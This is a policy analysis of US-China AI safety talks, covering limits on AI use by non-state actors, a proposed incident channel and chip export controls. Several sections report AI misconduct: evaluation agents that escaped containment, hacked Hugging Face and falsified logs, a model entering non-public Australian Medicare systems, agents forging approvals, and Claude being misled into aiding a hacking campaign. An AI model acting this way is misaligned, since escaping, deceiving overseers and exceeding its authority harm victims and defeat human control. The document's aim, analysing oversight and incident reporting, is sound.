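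A person who approves each target may still have little control. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had little time to decide, accepted the classification and shot down the jet, killing both men on board. A Pentagon advisory board later reviewed the Patriot's performance and found that the system was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software.

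Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act faster than an enemy. He fears that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless there are clear limits on which decisions can be made without people. He also thinks analysts lack concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start, widen or prolong a war, and wants them to develop some before "paying a terrible price".

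## Keeping dangerous AI capabilities from non-state actors

Analysts often describe non-state actors, meaning people and groups that do not act for a government, as the easiest subject for the United States and China to work on together, because neither government wants AI to help a criminal gang or a terrorist group. Rules on military AI are harder to agree on because both armed forces want to use AI in their own weapons, so any rule would require them to give something up.

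Both the United States and China would suffer from attacks by non-state actors. An engineered disease would cross borders, and criminals use ransomware against hospitals in both countries. Preventing such attacks also doesn't require either government to limit its own weapons. Both countries accepted this reasoning for older weapons in 2004, when they voted for UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors.

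The argument is stronger for biology than for hacking. Both countries have joined the treaty that bans biological weapons, so neither officially has any to protect, although each has questioned the other's compliance. No such treaty covers hacking, which both governments use for spying and prepare to use in war.

### What each government has said

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became interested in the subject because he was worried about banks. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed serious software flaws by May 2026, and that officials feared criminals or terrorists would use it to disrupt financial markets. The Treasury was helping the 11 largest American banks repair their systems at the time.

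On 1 September, Bessent called for more guardrails to prevent non-state actors from building their own models, according to *Scott Bessent says 19 of the G20 finance ministers agreed to address* (Hussein and Rugaber, 2026). On 21 September, the day after his talks with Vice-Premier He Lifeng, he told CNBC he wanted protocols "so both sides can agree on what the leading AI dangers are". His examples, quoted in *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, were uncontrollable agents, non-state actors and "cyber non-state actors".

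These statements describe different problems. In May Bessent wanted to keep such groups from getting powerful models, but in September he spoke of stopping them from building models. Few criminals could afford to train a frontier model. They are much more likely to misuse a commercial one or download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

Chinese officials have been less specific. The official account of the 20 September talks has one sentence on AI and does not mention non-state actors (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Five days earlier, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun had said that China was improving its laws and rules "to prevent the abuse and misuse of AI" (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks*, 2026). In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries should guard against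 risks and discuss global rules and standards (Global Times, *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026).

The closest Chinese counterpart to Bessent's warning came from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, whose ministry runs China's intelligence service and secret police. Chen wrote in September that AI was "drastically lowering the technical barriers and costs" of cyberattacks (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of this change but did not claim that anyone had used them against China.

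But the first of Chen's six risks was political. He warned of "hostile forces and individuals with ulterior motives" who use AI to spread rumours and stir up opposition. The US government would call some of those people dissidents, so the two governments do not yet agree on which non-state actors are dangerous.

### Evidence on cyberattacks

The evidence that AI could help attackers is strongest for hacking. In April 2026 AISI, the British testing institute, reported that an early version of the AI model Mythos had completed the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. It was the first model to complete the attack. The simulation had no security staff trying to stop the intruder, so the result applies best to small, poorly defended networks.

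Developers have reached similar conclusions about their own models. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber risk, the highest in its safety framework. The company gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities. Such limits delay the spread of these abilities more than they prevent it, since open-weight models have been reaching similar cyber skills within months.

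There are also real cases of misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used its Claude model to search for software flaws. Martin reports that the group found several "zero-days" in a major security product. These are flaws that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. Anthropic identified two of the group's members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

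Martin notes that reports of software flaws reached record levels after June, but nobody had yet observed a proportionate increase in cyberattacks. Defenders may be finding and repairing flaws first, or attackers may need more time. A successful intrusion can also go unnoticed for months.

### Evidence on biological weapons

In biology, the best public experiment found that AI models helped novices much less than the models' test scores had suggested. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from genetic material. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results.

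About 5.2 per cent of the AI group (four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group (five people). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (success was less likely with AI) to 2.62 times.

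Because so few people finished, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. It also ran from June to August 2025, and no comparable trial has tested the stronger models of 2026. It is still good evidence against the idea that a model which answers biology questions like an expert can turn a beginner into one. Much laboratory skill is manual, and a beginner may not know what to ask the model.

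In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it had not crossed the threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Non-state groups can be well resourced. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts to spread anthrax failed, partly because it used a harmless strain, a mistake that a good adviser might have caught.

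### Chinese work on the same dangers

Chinese researchers have run tests much like the American ones. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published an assessment of the risks from Chinese and foreign models, including hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It set a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for unacceptable danger. No model crossed the yellow line for hacking. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had crossed it, and said a firmer judgment would need more detailed study.

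DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, acknowledged in a September 2025 *Nature* article on its R1 model that users could trick the model into producing plans for making explosives, and that further training by outsiders could undo its protections.

Government guidance has also become more specific. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, opens by warning that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale. It also lists prohibited uses of downloaded open models, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The framework is not law, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in that report, expects regulators to use it as a standard when supervising companies.

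Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, said in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. The published work supports his view. Experts in both countries would understand a proposal for joint action, whatever their governments thought of it.

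### Four things the governments could do together

Quartz (2026) reported in July that China wanted technical rather than political discussions on AI. Four possible measures would fit that preference, but the two governments have not announced agreement on any of them.

The first concerns companies that make DNA to order. A researcher sends the company a genetic sequence and receives the DNA by post. To screen an order, the company compares the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Many firms do this voluntarily, but a buyer whom one firm refuses can try another, or split an order between an American and a Chinese supplier so that neither sees all of it. A 2024 US framework covered only buyers with federal research funding, and Trump ordered a revision in May 2025. Under a joint measure, each government would require every DNA maker in its country to screen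 all orders, and each would tell the other about suspicious customers it had turned away. This would also work against terrorists who did not use AI.

The governments could also protect the weights of closed models from theft. Washington would set minimum security rules for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Beijing would do the same for Chinese companies that keep their best models private. Each would warn the other if criminals stole a dangerous model. The United States would currently gain more from this because most leading closed models are American. Both countries would also lose some ability to spy on each other's AI companies, since security that keeps out criminals also hinders intelligence services.

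Testing models for misuse before release would build on what both countries already do. CAISI, a centre in the US Commerce Department, tests American models, and China requires security reviews before a company offers an AI service to the public. Each government could promise to test a version of each new model without safeguards, to check whether it would help someone plan a biological or cyber attack. It would then tell the other government which dangers it had tested for and what it did when a model failed. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected in November would be a start.

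The two governments would help each other most directly by sharing warnings about specific groups. In the Hunan case, for example, American officials could have passed Anthropic's account details to Beijing, and Chinese police could have questioned the students. China would send similar information about suspects in the United States. The two countries already cooperate against drug trafficking and telephone and online fraud. According to Global Times, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that this work had "yielded positive results". To avoid helping China pursue dissidents, Washington would have to limit the exchange to named crimes, such as attacks on hospitals or attempts to obtain a pathogen.

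### When a state is behind the attack

Each government suspects the other of using or tolerating the hackers it would be asked to stop. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

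According to Anthropic, the attackers told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing a client's defences. They divided the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. It also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

Anthropic did not publish the technical evidence outsiders would need to check who was responsible. Beijing routinely denies carrying out such operations and makes accusations of its own. In October 2025 China's state security ministry accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps the country's official time.

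This suspicion makes it much harder to share warnings. If American officials told Beijing how a company had caught a group of hackers, China's own hackers could learn to avoid detection. Either government might also exploit a software flaw it had learned about from a warning before helping to repair it. Chinese rules require companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and American agencies keep some flaws secret for their own use. According to Reuters, Bessent believed in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

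The obstacle is smaller when each government acts within its own borders. China doesn't need to trust American intelligence to make its DNA synthesis companies screen orders, and it benefits from screening even if the United States breaks its promises. On hacking, the two governments could begin with groups that neither has reason to protect, such as a ransomware gang that has attacked hospitals in both countries. That would leave out state-backed groups, which are often the most skilled. Cooperation is therefore easier on biology, though the evidence that AI is already helping attackers is stronger for hacking.

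### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models limit what any agreement could achieve, because nobody can withdraw copies people have already downloaded. A new agreement would cover only later models and would not bind developers in other countries.

There is a case for openness, however. In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face. The Standard reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse the break-in because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. A ban on open models would have prevented Hugging Face from using it.

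Openness is also part of China's industrial strategy. Martin writes that analysts see it partly as a way to spread Chinese technology and influence standards abroad. Chen criticised closed systems in the same article where he warned about hacking. Beijing would probably treat an American proposal against open weights as an attack on Chinese companies.

A rule based on test results would be easier to defend because it would apply to both countries. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version of the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They released the models after finding that even this version stayed below the company's "High" risk level. Both governments could ask developers to run the same kind of test and keep a model closed if it failed.

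Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. In a 2025 experiment, researchers from AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of small models. This did not reduce the models' ability in other subjects, and they resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the missing knowledge. A user could still supply the information in a prompt. The method is also much less promising against hacking, because a model that writes and repairs software well has learned most of what an attacker needs.

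### Testing without teaching

Shared tests could spread dangerous knowledge. To find out whether a model can help make a pathogen, a tester has to ask about the steps where people usually fail, so a list of good questions also reveals which steps are hardest. A hacking test built on an unpatched software flaw contains a working attack. A foreign intelligence service could also use test results to identify which model is most worth stealing.

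The governments could avoid much of this by testing their own models and sharing only an outline of the method. For example, they might agree that a biology test should compare novices with and without AI, as the 2025 trial did, while each wrote its own questions. To test hacking, they could use software flaws that companies had already fixed. But neither government could confirm that the other had set a hard enough test or reported the result honestly.

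American and Chinese testers could give sensitive details to an outside organisation that controls access to them. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI could redesign toxins so that DNA-screening software missed them, and described a fix. They left the most dangerous details out of the paper and gave them to IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, which checks who applicants are and why they want the data before granting access. For a similar arrangement to work between the United States and China, both governments would have to accept the same organisation and let it refuse access to their own scientists.

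## The AI incident channel and what it needs to work

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 is meant to keep either government from mistaking an accident in the other country for an attack. It can work only if officials learn of the accident in time and the government that receives the warning has a reason to believe it. Neither country has yet made arrangements to meet these two conditions.

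### What the two governments agreed

Each government devoted one sentence to the channel, promising to establish it but giving no details. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sentences, which are identical except for the name of the technology.

On 20 September, before the summit, American officials proposed giving notice of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to Stanciuc. In November, Bessent spoke of a direct way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models, EconoTimes reports. China's Commerce Ministry, in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, named He Lifeng and Bessent as heads of the dialogue but did not say who would run the channel. At least five questions about the channel remain open.

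| Undecided | Choice the governments face |
|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | Only escaped agents, or also stolen models, AI-assisted crime and mistakes by military AI |
| Threshold | Any unauthorised access, or only serious harm |
| Staff | Senior officials, or a technical team on duty day and night |
| Message | A bare alert, or enough detail for the victim to stop the damage |
| Duty to answer | None, or an acknowledgement within a fixed time |

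China was slow to confirm the channel. When a reporter asked on 24 September whether China had agreed to an emergency line, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said to ask the responsible department, according to Yicai. China confirmed the channel two days later. VOA reports that in mid-November, Reuters' sources said the channel was not yet operational and the two governments had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. By 4 December, neither government had announced that the channel was open.

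The two armed forces are working on a separate arrangement. China's Foreign Ministry said in September that the countries would sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). A mistake by a military AI system could therefore fall under either channel, and each side could assume it was being handled through the other one.

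### The incidents behind the proposal

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation with about 1,200 agents that it believed it had cut off from the internet. About 700 of them got out, attacked Hugging Face and took private data, according to the Chinese technology blogger Wang Zhiyuan. They had coordinated through more than 70,000 messages on a board they set up. VOA reports that they also falsified logs to hide what they had done.

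The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The US government could not have warned anyone for nine days after the attack began, because OpenAI itself did not know. If the victim had been Chinese, the Chinese government would have needed a way to ask the US government about the intrusion, and the US government would have needed to ask every American laboratory.

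OpenAI has also acknowledged that one of its models entered non-public parts of the Australian government's Medicare statistics service in June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The press accounts don't give the date OpenAI discovered this intrusion, or the date it first told the American or Australian government about either case, so the delay between discovery and notification, which matters most to an incident channel, is unknown.

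Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington, but China would have had more. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a similar intrusion was not deliberate.

Wang thinks another episode helped bring about the channel. On 18 September CNN reported, citing four sources, that an American special operations analyst had used a chatbot in the spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. According to the chatbot's report, the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment.

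Wang's argument relies on timing, since the New York talks began two days after the CNN report. But Bessent had already said he would discuss AI risks there, and neither government has linked the two events. The ship case is better evidence of how broadly the governments might need to define an incident. A false statement from a chatbot nearly led American troops to board a Chinese ship, even though no agent escaped and no computer network was damaged.

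### One case from start to finish

Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco is training an agent to manage computer networks. One Friday night the agent gets onto the internet against its instructions and starts using other people's machines, including servers at a hospital in Chengdu. The hospital's records and scanners stop working, and ambulances have to go to other hospitals.

The hospital's technicians notice within minutes, but they can see only that someone abroad has broken in. The laboratory may take days to notice anything, especially if the agent has altered its own logs.

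The Chinese government is the first to hear of a serious cyber incident in China. Rules that took effect in November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report one to the authorities within an hour, and most other network operators within four hours.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society and Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, write in Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* that no US federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. In September six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on safety controls, but it sets no deadline for reporting incidents and does not require the companies to notify regulators. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, is working on ways for the government to receive incident reports, but it has no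 regulatory powers.

A California law in force since January 2026 gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, so a laboratory that loses control of a model without hurting anyone might decide that it has nothing to report. The state may pass reports on to the federal government but does not have to. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline, which is still a long time for a government that suspects an attack.

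If the laboratory finds the agent on Saturday afternoon and volunteers the news to Washington, American officials must decide whether to tell Beijing. The experts VOA interviewed would set different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. By that standard, Washington should send a warning before it knows what the agent did. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. But an official applying the American proposal of September could conclude that shutting down one hospital was not a national security event.

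If Washington sends a message, it should include information the hospital can use: when the intrusion began, which systems the agent reached, whether it is still running, and how technicians can recognise it and shut it out. The message should also state that no American agency ordered the intrusion and name an engineer the Chinese side can call. Washington could leave out how the model works.

A duty officer in Beijing would confirm receipt, ask whether the agent had reached other Chinese networks, and perhaps send back traces from the hospital's servers. No published commitment requires him to do any of this. If he stays silent, Washington cannot tell whether Beijing doubts the message, failed to pass it on, or is preparing a response.

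To contain the agent, the laboratory stops every copy it controls and the hospital removes whatever the agent left behind. Both sides have to check that no copy is still running elsewhere. This check depends heavily on the laboratory being frank with its own government.

Closing the case would take longer, because the governments would have to agree that the danger had passed and settle what each would tell the public. Chinese rules require the hospital to file a summary within 30 days of dealing with the incident. The laboratory has no matching federal duty, so the American half of the record might stay in a company's files. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues in 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that without a notification system the two countries cannot build a record of cases or learn how the risks are changing.

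The gaps are different if the laboratory is in Hangzhou and the hospital is in Ohio. A 2022 US law calls on operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the government has been slow to write the rule needed to implement it. China's reporting rules deal mainly with damage to networks in China, so they probably would not require the Hangzhou laboratory to report harm its agent had done abroad.

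Chinese officials could still order the laboratory to explain itself, because the state has wide powers over technology companies, but they would have difficulty knowing what to ask. Lee and Hedlin write that the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries and the planning commission share oversight of AI, and that some agencies lack technical skill. Many of the best specialists work at private research institutes, which cannot demand a company's models or internal logs. The American government also has limited capacity. Its main testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's.

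An open-weight model would make the Ohio case even harder. If the agent ran on a copy that an unknown user had downloaded, the Chinese government might first learn of the incident from the United States.

### How much a warning should reassure

A warning helps the victim only if the sender would be much less likely to send one after a real attack.

A suspicious government whose country was the victim might, for example, start by assuming that out of 100 intrusions like the one in Chengdu, 80 are deliberate attacks and 20 are accidents. Such an assumption is plausible. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, has published a warning that distrust between the major powers could easily lead them to take AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation.

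Suppose that 80 of every 100 incidents are attacks and 20 are accidents. The other government sends a warning in 90 per cent of accidents and also, as a cover story, in 30 per cent of attacks. The victim would receive 18 warnings from accidents and 24 from attacks, so after a warning the chance of an attack is 24 in 42, or about 57 per cent. That is lower than 80 per cent, but still too high to reassure a government that is considering retaliation.

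Suppose the sender lies less often and sends a warning in only 5 per cent of attacks. The victim still receives 18 honest warnings but only four false ones, so the chance of an attack falls to four in 22, or about 18 per cent. This drop comes entirely from the sender's record of honesty, since the wording of the message and the equipment that carried it are the same in both cases.

How quickly laboratories detect their accidents matters nearly as much. If they detect them so late that the government can warn of only 30 per cent in time, the victim would receive six honest warnings and four false ones. The chance of an attack after a warning would then be 40 per cent, even though the sender is as honest as before. A domestic reporting law would therefore make warnings more believable as well as more likely to arrive.

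A channel can also make matters worse when no warning arrives. If 20 of 100 incidents are accidents and 80 are attacks, and prompt warnings come in 90 per cent of accidents and 5 per cent of attacks, then two accidents and 76 attacks would go unannounced. Silence should therefore raise the victim's estimate of the chance that it was attacked from 80 per cent to about 97 per cent. That inference is sound only if the other government learns of nearly all its accidents. In July, an American government that knew nothing would also have been silent, and a Chinese victim that trusted the channel could have taken the silence as a sign of guilt.

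Real officials do not have such percentages and would have to estimate them from experience, but the channel has no history yet. A government planning one large attack might also behave honestly for years and then lie about that attack. A good record should therefore reduce suspicion of routine warnings more than suspicion of warnings sent during a confrontation over Taiwan.

### Dishonest, mistaken and missing messages

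A false warning could gain an attacker several days. The victim cannot easily check the warning because, as Wang points out, a company can keep its code secret and no outside body has the right to examine it. Expecting every warning to include what the victim needs to end the intrusion would partly solve this. A government that had ordered the attack would then have to give up its access to be believed. That would deter an attacker who wanted to remain inside a network, but not one who had already done the damage.

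Outside auditors could help establish what happened in an incident. On 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety. They also agreed to announce controls meant to keep models from entering outside systems unexpectedly. Lee and Hedlin want the auditors to have a duty to report, and an industry association or a government agency to choose and pay them. A company that pays its own auditor can replace one who is too frank. Beijing might still doubt an American auditor, but an American official would know more before sending the message.

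The receiving government can also abuse the channel. It might publish a warning as a confession, or use the details to look for weaknesses in the sender's systems. Wang describes a Chinese worry that if one side alone decided what counted as an incident, it could use the channel to pressure the other at any time. Beijing therefore insists on equal terms. These might initially burden Washington more, because OpenAI, an American company, was responsible for both the Hugging Face and the Australian intrusions.

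Officials would soon ignore warnings if they received too many. CLTR, a British research organisation, logged 1,664 cases of AI systems escaping control between February and early August 2026, including 306 in July, according to Wang. Most did no substantial harm. In some, agents forged a user's approval or deleted files without permission, and neither foreign ministry would want an urgent alert about those.

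Yuyuan Tantian proposes a shared severity scale that would define what counts as a major risk and which kinds of behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. Triolo wants dedicated technical staff to handle incidents, perhaps within existing AI safety institutions. They could exchange minor reports, withdraw mistaken ones and refer only grave cases to senior officials. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks word of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. Yuyuan Tantian's and Triolo's proposals fit together well because the staff could use the agreed scale to decide when to alert a minister.

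Secrecy makes such reporting harder. A laboratory may fear that a report will reveal a flaw to hackers or a method to competitors, and both governments want to hide how they detect intruders. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods but will last only if both sides protect sensitive information. Chan suggests starting with technical exchanges that reveal little, according to EconoTimes. A warning about the Chengdu hospital could qualify, since it would mostly describe the hospital's own servers.

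Chinese commentators have emphasized obligations more. Yuyuan Tantian wants rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly and in what detail, and what happens if it doesn't. Penalties for not reporting are the least likely of these to survive negotiation. Neither government has accepted penalties in any of its AI commitments so far, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship can support.

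Each country can set domestic rules without the other's consent. Lee and Hedlin propose that Washington require testing of the most advanced models and that China's internet regulator define what companies must report, while technical bodies develop and confirm the tests. They also think Beijing should consider its own version of Trump's task force. For open models, Z.ai and Concordia AI are preparing a scheme that would grade each model as safe to publish in full, safe only for gradual release with controlled access, or on hold until a review is complete.

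California might act before Congress. Jerry McNerney, a state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that the state could try cooperation first and let others follow. Many of the leading American laboratories are there, so a shorter state deadline would speed up a large share of the reports. But under the US Constitution, a state needs Congress's consent to make agreements with a foreign power, and only the federal government can send Beijing an official assurance that it did not order an attack.

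The hardest failure to prevent is one side not answering during a political crisis, and China's record with earlier hotlines gives American officials reason to expect it. A Chinese duty officer may not answer a call if he needs permission from senior leaders to say anything. The governments could authorise technical staff on both sides to acknowledge any message within an hour without commenting on it, and have them exchange test messages every week. A missed test during a calm period would at least expose the problem before an emergency in which a hospital, for example, depended on a reply.

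## Chip export controls in the talks

Stanciuc notes that Beijing has wanted to reopen American export controls on advanced chips more consistently than any other subject. Washington has refused to discuss them in the AI talks but has traded parts of them in talks on tariffs and minerals. There is no public evidence that either government has exchanged a chip rule for a commitment on AI risk.

### What the controls restrict

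Developers train a frontier model on tens of thousands of specialised chips that run together for weeks or months, and they need more chips to serve the finished model to users. A company with less computing power can run fewer experiments and train fewer large models. Governments can also control chips more easily than code or ideas, because very few companies can design or make the best ones. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan.

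The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls in October 2022. According to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls*, they restricted China's access to advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. They also limited how Americans could help Chinese chipmakers and covered some foreign goods made with American technology, so a chip could fall under the rules without entering the United States.

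The official reason for the controls is military. *Export Controls* (2024), a report by the GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, notes that the same chips can support medical diagnosis or model nuclear explosions. But shortly before the rules came out, Jake Sullivan, who later led Biden's AI diplomacy with China, described a wider aim. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

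| Date | American step | AI talks at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | None |
| 17 October 2023 | Extension to weaker chips and to Chinese-owned companies abroad, in force from 17 November | Biden and Xi agreed to AI talks at Woodside on 15 November |
| 2 December 2024 | Extension to advanced memory chips and more chipmaking equipment | Lima statement on nuclear weapons on 16 November |
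| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, requiring licences for advanced chips worldwide; in May, Trump's officials said they would not enforce it | None |
| April 2025 | Halt to sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China | None |
| July 2025 | Reversal of the H20 halt | None; trade talks under way |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Licensed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip | None |
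| 16 November 2026 | Rule on remote access through data centres abroad, in force from 19 November | Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November |

### Renting chips abroad

The early rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips, so they rented time on them in foreign data centres, which appeared to be lawful, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. In January 2025 the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it was for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies.

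The November 2026 rule is meant to stop this. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Leading American laboratories use systems of more than 100,000 chips. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence.

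The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list. The rule has exceptions, mainly for American companies.

Lawyers have questioned whether BIS has the power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, and that it had supported a bill in Congress to change the law. That bill had not become law when the rule came out. BIS now also argues that its 2023 rule already covered data centres whose main remote user was Chinese, which could mean that some companies have been breaking the law for three years.

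### China's protests and its control of rare earths

At the 2024 AI meeting in Geneva, China could only complain about the controls. It has more leverage in trade, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, makes most of the powerful magnets that carmakers and weapons manufacturers need, and dominates the supply of several other metals. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington extended its chip controls, Beijing banned the export of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these metals in electronics and munitions.

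The next dispute was about Chinese chips. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance warning that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking American rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. China's Commerce Ministry called the guidance "unilateral bullying and protectionism" and said anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be breaking Chinese law, as Shine's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'* reports. The ministry also said the guidance undermined the agreement the two countries had just reached in their Geneva trade talks, which were not about AI safety.

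China used rare earths most forcefully that autumn. On 29 September 2025 the United States introduced its Affiliates Rule, which applied American trade blacklists to any company at least half owned by companies already on them (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). Ten days later Beijing announced broad controls on rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff and limits on software exports. The Chinese Commerce Ministry replied that its measures were defensive and not a ban, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Glavnoe, a Ukrainian news site.

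China imposed its first broad controls on rare earths in April 2025 in response to Trump's tariffs, not chip rules. But the autumn dispute showed both governments that each could cut off supplies the other could not quickly replace.

### What the governments have traded

The clearest exchange of concessions followed the Busan summit of October 2025. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November, and China suspended the controls it had announced on 9 October, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025).

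The H20 reversal was probably also part of a trade, although American officials gave conflicting accounts. In June 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent denied that Washington was offering chips in return for rare earths. When the government agreed in July to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, he called the ban a "negotiating chip" used in the trade talks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal on magnets.

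The H200 sales are harder to describe as a concession to China, because Beijing has bought so few. Trump approved them in December 2025 on condition that the US government receive 25 per cent of the revenue. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) confirmed the change, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licences. But Beijing told its companies to pause purchases while it decided how to handle them. In February an American official told Congress that, as far as he knew, his department had not yet approved any sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China*.

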